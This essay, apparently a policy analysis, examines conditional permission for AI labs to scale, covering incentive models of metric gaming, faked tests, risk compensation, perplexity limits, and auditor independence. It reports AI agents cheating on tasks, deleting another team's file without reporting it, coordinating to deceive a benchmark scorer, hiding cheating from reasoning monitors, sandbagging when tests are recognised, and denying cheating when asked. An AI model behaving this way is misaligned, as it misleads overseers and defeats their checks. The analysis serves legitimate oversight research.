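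No weighting would work if cheating and copying were each worth 5 marks an hour. The student could then match an hour of study with 24 minutes of each and have 12 minutes left to earn more marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum of the measures will induce the intended work unless this kind of substitution is possible, in which case no formula where better marks always help the student will induce it. A regulator should therefore worry less about how to combine the measures than about which measures to use.

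Ideally, real safety work would improve all the measures used to score an AI developer at once, while gaming them would take a separate effort for each. If a lab really fixes a model's habit of deceiving users, the improvement should appear in outsiders' tests, in the lab's own monitoring and in the record of incidents after release.

Adding metrics does not help if one easy activity improves a developer's score on all of them. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), scores on around half of AI safety benchmarks correlate closely with models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. A developer could raise its scores on many of these benchmarks, and so earn permission to scale further, just by scaling up to build a stronger model.

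Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the evaluator knows how each activity affects each measure. Teachers have a fair idea of this, but AI assessors often do not. Keeping the test secret, as the US government does with its standard for releasing models, is a weak substitute for this knowledge. People learn about the standard from the decisions based on it, and insiders learn fastest.

A pass-or-fail test changes the incentive again. Kleinberg and Raghavan's student always wants a higher mark. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work and models people who try to pass with reasonably high probability. A developer facing such a test would therefore stop both gaming it and doing real safety work once it was confident of passing.

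### Tests that a developer can fake

Some developers might go beyond choosing convenient work and falsify what the assessor sees. Carmakers have done this with defeat devices, software that recognises an emissions test and cuts emissions only during the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask how to design a test when a firm can secretly make its product look better than it is, but bigger lies cost the firm more.

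An assessor can allow for faking by setting the pass mark above the standard it actually requires. Suppose that systems range in true safety from 0 to 100, and that 50 is safe enough. Permission to scale is worth $100 million to a developer and faking costs $5 million a point, so a developer will fake at most 20 points. If the pass mark is 50, developers can get any system with a true score above 30 approved. If it is 70, the developer of a system with a true score of 50 can just afford to reach it, but the developer of a system at 45 can't. Developers whose systems score between 50 and 70 now have to fake points too, but the assessor approves only systems that are safe enough.

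Raising the pass mark can't deter faking if faking is cheap enough. At $1.5 million a point, a developer whose system deserves 40 could fake a perfect 100 for $90 million and still make a profit of $10 million. Under the best test in the model, a system with an honest score of 40 would then have a one-in-ten chance of approval. That chance would be worth $10 million to the developer, so faking would be no more profitable than reporting the honest score. The assessor knowingly approves some bad systems to avoid approving every bad system whose developer can afford to fake.

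No regulator could defend this policy to the public if the approved systems might cause a catastrophe, so in practice the regulator has to make faking harder or riskier. Perez-Richet and Skreta note that the risks can include fines and damage to a firm's reputation if someone discovers the manipulation. Technology that detects falsification also helps, because the assessor can discount a result according to how much manipulation the technology finds. Detection helps most when faking is easy and carries little risk. If faking takes no effort and carries no risk, a test without detection provides no useful information.

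The pass mark the assessor needs also depends on how much permission is worth. If permission were worth $200 million and faking still cost $5 million a point, developers would fake up to 40 points, and the assessor would need a pass mark of 90. As scaling becomes more valuable, a test that used to work can stop working even if nobody has invented a new way to cheat.

Car regulation suggests that firms do respond to such incentives. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) document "startling increases" in the gaming of carbon emission ratings in the EU. In a brief on the same research, they estimate that a policy based on the ratings roughly triples what a single firm gains from gaming when all the others are honest. They also find that car buyers benefit on the whole, because gaming saves manufacturers money and part of the saving reaches customers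 as lower prices. An AI company's customers might likewise get cheaper and better models, but that would do little to make up for any danger to everyone else.

### When permission uses up the safety gain

A developer can do honest safety work, earn an accurate score and still leave the world no safer. This happens through rebound, in which the developer uses the permission it earned for riskier activity that cancels out the safety gain.

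Suppose each unit of added capability carries a 0.5% chance of disaster and a lab adds four units a year. Its hazard rate, the chance of a disaster per year if none has happened yet, is about 2%. The lab's safety researchers then cut the hazard per unit by 40%, to 0.3%. At the old speed, the hazard rate would fall to 1.2%. But if the regulator rewards the lab by letting it go 1.67 times as fast, it adds about 6.7 units a year and the hazard rate returns to 2%. In general, if safety work cuts the hazard per unit by a fraction c, multiplying the lab's speed by 1/(1 − c) cancels the gain. Doubling the speed cancels a 50% cut, and a tenfold increase cancels a 90% cut.

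Supporters of conditional permission can object that risk per year is the wrong measure. If the lab is heading for a fixed destination 20 units away, its total risk on the way falls from roughly 10% to 6%, however fast it goes.

The objection is sound if the hazard of each step does not depend on when the lab takes it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, however, the hazard rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so a faster lab reaches dangerous levels of capability with less safety knowledge. The final stretch of development in the paper's model takes 18 months at full speed and would take 30 months at 60% of that speed, so a lab allowed to go at full speed has a year less for safety research. Whether the reward is harmless therefore depends on how much researchers could have learned in that year.

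Companies may also give up safety gains when no rule encourages it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance less dangerous, but companies respond by raising performance to outcompete their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. In rare cases total risk can rise, though Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

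The benefit of a safety breakthrough remains when companies can't practically raise performance any further. Reckless companies are the most likely to be in this position because they already push performance as far as it will go. A modest breakthrough may therefore do more good among reckless companies than among fairly careful ones, which still have room to take more risk.

A legal limit on scaling could put careful companies in the same position, because they could no longer use a safety breakthrough to gain extra performance. Conditional permission removes this protection if the limit rises in response to the breakthrough.

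Greater performance can also make safety more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a company's safety as s = A·X^α·p^(−θ), where X is what it spends on safety, p is its performance, A is its skill at safety work, α sets the returns to spending, and θ sets how quickly performance reduces safety. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, a company that doubles its performance must spend four times as much to stay equally safe. A safety budget that was generous when the company earned permission to scale may be far too small once it has scaled.

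Even a lab with no rivals might offset safety gains by developing more capability. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a lab that chooses how much capability C to develop after others have done an amount S of safety work. The lab values a catastrophe at zero and survival at C + k, where k is the value it places on life without AI. If the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), the lab does best by setting C = S − k, or C = 0 if S − k is negative.

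With k = 1 and S = 1, the lab builds nothing and survival is certain. If S rises to 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival falls to 61%. At S = 4, it chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47%. The lab's choice is rational by its own standards, because the extra value it gets from AI justifies the risk. Similarly, if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so fewer planes would crash in total.

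This result depends on the lab always gaining from more capability. If the lab had no use for capability beyond C = 3, raising S to 30 would bring the chance of survival back up to about 90%. Aviation followed a similar path. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, airlines had little to gain from flying them recklessly, so further safety work made each flight much safer.

### What happened with safer cars

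Economists have argued about the size of this effect since the 1970s, mostly by studying cars. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) trace the idea to Lave and Weber in 1970, but Peltzman (1975) made it famous with *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, which found evidence that American drivers took more risks after the government required safer cars. He also claimed that additional deaths among people outside the cars offset the benefit to the people inside.

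Later studies mostly found a smaller offsetting effect. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to research in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but concluded that the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

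Ordinary drivers, then, seem unlikely to take enough extra risk to cancel out the benefit of safety equipment, but racing drivers respond more. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in which compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while accidents per race increased. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that this is because driving slightly faster can win a race, while a commuter gains very little from it. AI companies that expect large profits from a short lead are probably more like the racing drivers.

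The car evidence also lacks the most important feature of conditional permission, which is that the regulator rewards safety by allowing more risk. Governments required seat belts without offering a higher speed limit to people who wore them, so any extra risk came from drivers' own choices. Under conditional permission, the regulator lets the developer scale further, and the resulting rebound in risk adds to whatever risks the developer would have added anyway. However, the regulator can also allow less scaling.

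### When the reward produces safety

In the worked example, the reward encourages real work only while V stays below L/(g − 1). Regulators can't do much about how badly companies want to scale, so they would mostly have to raise this limit. Improving assessment enough to cut g from 1.5 to 1.25 would raise it from 4 to 8. Doubling L would have the same effect, and regulators might do that by making developers pay for more of the harm they cause. If score-only work earned no more points than real work, the reward would encourage real work however large V was.

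The rule also has to reward the companies that can do the safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and others that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety requirement on only the companies that adapt the system can make the final products less safe than having no requirement. In the paper's example, a requirement on the original developer alone improves safety slightly.

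Holmstrom and Milgrom's results support putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A lab could have one team prepare for assessments and another do safety research, without tying the researchers' bonuses to the assessment score. This would bring the lab closer to the case of separate costs, in which a larger reward does not reduce real safety work. OpenAI's plan to tie managers' performance reviews to safety cases would combine the two kinds of task in one job if those managers also decide how much time their staff spend on safety research.

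Once the safety measures are good, a regulator can give developers a stronger incentive to score well on them. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose a contest in which every model must meet a minimum standard and models that beat their peers earn an extra reward. In their experiments, this raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules. If the measures were bad, the same contest would also make developers compete harder to look safe.

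Finally, the extra speed has to be small enough that the rule reduces total hazard even if the regulator approves some labs by mistake. Suppose honest labs cut their hazard per unit of capability by 40%, labs that fake their results don't cut it at all, and the regulator can't tell them apart. If every approved lab may go 1.3 times as fast, an honest lab's hazard rate falls by 22% and a faking lab's rises by 30%, so the rule lowers the total as long as fewer than about 42% of approved labs are faking. If they may go 1.6 times as fast, an honest lab's hazard rate falls by only 4%, and the rule raises the total if more than one in sixteen approved labs is faking. A smaller permission also gives developers less reason to fake, but if it is too small, they may not bother with the safety work either.

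## How well an AI system's safety and capability can be measured

Under conditional permission to scale, an assessor has to measure a model's capability to know whether it has reached the limit, and its safety to know whether the developer may exceed that limit. A developer that wants to keep scaling benefits from a low capability score and a high safety score, so it has a reason to distort both.

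### Perplexity as a measure of capability

The common limits that Pachocki proposed in November start from perplexity. Testers measure it right after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. This average is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a better model would have a lower loss.

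OpenAI calculates loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token. A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%.

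He argues for using loss as the measure because most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to compress a huge body of data, and compressing data well is equivalent to predicting it well. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, loss can track progress towards them before anyone has thought of a test for them. Loss also works as a measure no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

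Loss can't be used to predict which abilities will appear at which level, though. Pachocki says he doesn't know which ones will appear in the next range, so anyone who set a limit at 0.70 would be guessing.

They might also have little time to choose. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

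A lower loss does not always mean a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 99.9% confidence and is right nine times in ten, while another answers with 80% confidence and is right eight times in ten. The first is more accurate, but its loss is higher, at 0.69 versus 0.50, because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

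### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

In his reply of December 4, Kaplan gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. The most damaging is that loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning, which he showed by comparing loss with Anthropic's internal capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that an index of this kind puts models and benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, so a model can get a score without taking every test. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

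| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that a lab could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. For instance, a lab that knew the test consisted of computer code could hold back some code from pretraining and teach it to the model later. Davidmanheim concedes that sabotaging the loss on a known dataset would be fairly trivial.

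This matters for g, the score gained from a unit of score-only work relative to a unit of real safety work. A lab that reached a common limit could spend years learning to monitor its models well enough to pass, or a few weeks making their loss look worse. If both let it keep scaling, g is very high. In the earlier example, raising g from 1.5 to 5 would lower the reward at which the lab abandons real safety work from 4 to 0.5.

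An assessor with access to a lab's internal records might catch the lab giving the regulator a misleading loss figure. Labs use loss to forecast how strong a model will be, so the lab would probably keep an accurate figure for its researchers. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan thinks regulatory scrutiny might deter this kind of gaming.

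Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push work into reinforcement learning. A lab that has reached the limit can't pretrain a better model, but it still has its chips, researchers and customers. It can put the best model the rule permits through far more reinforcement learning, which makes the model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path".

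Flawed training tasks, or environments, can teach a model to cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If 2% of environments are flawed, a lab that expands from 5,000 environments to 20,000 increases the number of flawed ones from 100 to 400, giving the model more opportunities to learn to cheat. The habit can also spread beyond the flawed tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

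It is unclear how much a limit would add to this, since labs have been expanding reinforcement learning quickly without one. Still, a rule meant to slow dangerous development should at least not favour the stage of training in which models learn to cheat.

### Comparing one lab with another

The loss also depends on how a lab splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two labs' models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 900 for each. If the first lab splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,300, the first reports a loss of 0.90 and the second 0.69. If labs had to stop once their loss fell below 0.70, the second lab would have to stop, while the first could continue for years.

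OpenAI researchers quickly replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are probably right, since dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the problem. But each lab also uses its own private code as the test text, and some code is easier to predict. oaoage reports that people can therefore compare the slopes of the labs' curves but not the figures themselves. A limit that applied equally to every lab would need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, and someone outside the labs to look after it.

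Pachocki proposed basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan's objections apply most to a version that uses perplexity alone. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers similar topics, with figures on how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute.

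A limit on overall capability would have caught o3. Compliance would also be harder to fake for a model on sale, because making the model look weak on benchmarks would put off customers, and customers would notice if it was much better than its results suggested. Nobody outside the lab could notice this if the lab used the model only for its own research.

Capability scores have problems too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that the distances between scores depend on modelling assumptions, much as raising IQ from 85 to 100 does not add the same amount of intelligence as raising it from 115 to 130. If so, a rule allowing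 each lab, say, five more points a year would be hard to defend.

### Safety scores and capability

Assessors have no measure of safety comparable to loss as a measure of capability, and mostly have to test how models behave. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues criticised safety benchmarks on which scores rise with general capability. A lab can earn points on these benchmarks with no effort beyond the scaling it already wanted to do, so g has no upper limit. Ren and colleagues urged researchers to build tests on which stronger models do not automatically do better.

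Newer tests try to measure how a model behaves instead of what it knows. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

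| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These cheating rates may still partly reflect capability. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, as one would expect if cheating simply fell as models improved. But Grok 4.7 cheated more than any of the four open-weight models tested, whose rates ran from 16.6% to 44.1%. Models also rank differently on another Gray Swan test, which measures whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads. Google's newest models were among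 the most resistant to these attacks. Developers therefore seem to have real influence over these scores beyond making their models more capable.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which should lower g by making it harder to train a model for the test. But the results are too imprecise for a strict gate. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%, so an assessor who required a rate below 5% couldn't be confident that the model had passed or failed.

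### Models that recognise a test

A low cheating rate in tests is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside them. Suppose a model cheats on 16% of tasks, except those it recognises as tests, where it never cheats. If it recognises 95% of tests, its measured cheating rate would be 0.8%, the same as for a model that never recognises tests and cheats on 0.8% of all tasks.

More capable models will probably be better at telling tests from real use. Pachocki expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" as loss falls. If he is right, scaling could raise a lab's safety scores even when its models behave no better in real use. The problem Ren and colleagues found would then return in tests designed to avoid it. A lab could raise g further, perhaps unintentionally, by training its models on environments that resemble well-known tests.

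A model's ability to detect that it is being tested can also distort its capability scores. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of whether the model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model that performed badly on purpose could stay below a capability threshold even if its developer did nothing to lower its score.

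OpenAI's accident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, is the clearest sign that agents act on what they know about a test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark. Knowing about the scorer made them behave worse. Whether recognizing a test raises or lowers a model's safety score probably depends on whether the model is trying to look well behaved or to complete the task.

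Asking models what they did does not help much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

### Penalising what a model writes

Developers can also look for cheating in a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. This has been one of the best ways to catch cheating because models have often discussed their shortcuts openly in these notes. In October 2026, Google reported on a case where a penalty for cheating also affected the reasoning.

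The evidence comes from a small training run that Google did not use for any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results from Google's report. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's reasoning continued to mention cheating about as often as before.

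If those features are a fair guide to how much the model cheated, 1,000 cheats at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. The number of silent cheats would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. An assessor who counted only suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

This is worse than ordinary score-only work, because training improved the apparent score while the model cheated more and became harder to catch. Nobody at Google had to intend this. If a lab's permission to scale depends on monitoring results, a penalty for openly discussed cheating is an obvious thing to add. The exact percentages come from one small run and may not carry over to other models. But the comparison run is fairly convincing evidence that the penalty on reasoning caused the model to stop discussing its cheating. An assessor would be wise to ask whether a developer had trained against the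 monitor whose results it was presenting.

### Measures that are harder to game

Some tests make cheating easier to detect by planting opportunities for it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds known loopholes to a set of computing tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. No person or AI system has to judge the agent's motives, so the agent can't improve its score with a persuasive explanation. But all the environments are public, so a developer could train a model to avoid those particular loopholes. A regulator could use the same method with secret loopholes that it replaced regularly.

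Paid attackers are another defence, because they change tactics when a developer fixes a weakness. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards without knowing which model they are attacking, and has awarded more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 round, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the hardest of 24 models to break to 11.4% for the easiest. A developer can't memorise the answers to this kind of test, so the easiest way to do well may be to build better safeguards. The test therefore has a low g for misuse by outsiders, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would misbehave unprompted.

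Even a good outside test can miss risks that appear only in use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it, and even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer could therefore get an excellent score for a single agent, then deploy thousands in teams that routinely cheat. Assessors could close this gap by testing agents in the groups that customers will use.

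Incident records avoid the problem of models recognising tests, because the model is doing real work when it misbehaves. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users of AI agents. The project classifies 17.2% of the reports as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access, and rates 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. A developer can't choose the tasks users give its model, and it would have to prevent many real failures to make such a record look much better.

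The reports are unverified public complaints that an AI system sorted into categories. Raw counts would also penalise popular models. If one model produced 200 reports from ten million tasks and another produced 50 from one million, the second would have 2.5 times the failure rate, but only the developers know how many tasks their models perform. A regulator would need those usage figures, along with reports of incidents inside the labs. The Rupture Brief notes that California's attorney general has accused OpenAI of losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing, and outsiders would not normally see such events.

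Tying permission to incident records would also make the records less reliable. A lab that loses permission when its staff report an accident has a reason to discourage reports, so g could rise from a low level once permission depended on the record. A regulator could counter this by punishing concealment much more severely than the incidents. Even then, the record would arrive too late for the worst risks, because a developer's score would fall only after a catastrophe had happened.

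## Who does the assessing and who can say no

A developer that can choose its auditor can also improve its score by hiring a lenient one. Auditors who depend on a company for work have a reason to give it the result it wants. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the state of Gujarat began to require annual audits of plants that were likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. The regulator also punished polluters, and in one year it cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that researchers later studied.

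Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

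About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers picked an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

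To measure lying under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the comparison plants without warning the auditors. For particulates from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, and had placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

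The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also emitting less pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. An honest audit put them at the most risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

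Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Without checks, better-paid auditors could still take bribes, and checks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily. The checks would be harder to copy, because a college can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but nobody has an instrument that shows whether a model would deceive its developer. A regulator could still recheck narrower claims, such as how many incidents a lab had or whether it trained a model on a test that the model later passed.

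### Private assessors licensed by government

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a version of private assessment for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy services from one of them. Competition would encourage the private regulators to invent better methods, which officials may lack the expertise to do themselves. But the companies would choose their regulator, as Gujarat's plants did, so the scheme relies on the government to withdraw licences from lenient regulators.

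*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay these private regulators. In the model, paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can easily fail, because companies learn how thorough each regulator is and adjust their behaviour. A thorough regulator's clients behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. The paper recommends paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

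An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose thorough work costs an assessor an extra $200,000 per company. Companies behave safely when their assessor is thorough. When the assessor is careless, they behave unsafely, and the assessor catches them 30% of the time. In the last row of the table, the government discovers half of the cases the careless assessor misses.

| How the government pays | Thorough assessor's average earnings | Careless assessor's average earnings |
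|---|---|---|
| $1 million for each unsafe company caught | −$200,000 | $300,000 |
| Flat fee of $1 million | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $1 million, withheld if the government discovers a miss | $800,000 | $650,000 |

A bounty can work if companies don't adjust to their assessor. Suppose half of them were unsafe regardless of who assessed them, and a thorough assessor caught 90% of those. The thorough assessor would earn $250,000 on average, and a careless one would earn $150,000. A flat fee always favours the careless assessor, because the extra work costs money and doesn't raise the fee.

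The third method works only if the government discovers at least about 29% of the misses. Below that, carelessness would again be more rewarding than care. A government that hands assessment to private firms therefore still needs enough experts of its own to check a sample of the firms' work.

### METR's work at Anthropic

AI companies still mostly choose their own outside assessors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company to check whether it kept its safety commitments. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

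The Ukrainian news site Internetua reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic had more control over the two assessments that METR published that autumn. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

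The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. This kind of verdict gives little support for further scaling, because a developer whose model is safe due to its limited capabilities can't assume that a more capable one will be safe too.

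For the second assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staff numbers. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

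In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

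That is a respectable reason, since a published guide to faster AI research could make the race worse. But the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the result. The main evidence they can see is a benchmark index on which Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable analyses of the same scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A public regulator could have checked the full evidence in confidence, without revealing it to rivals. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backs a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

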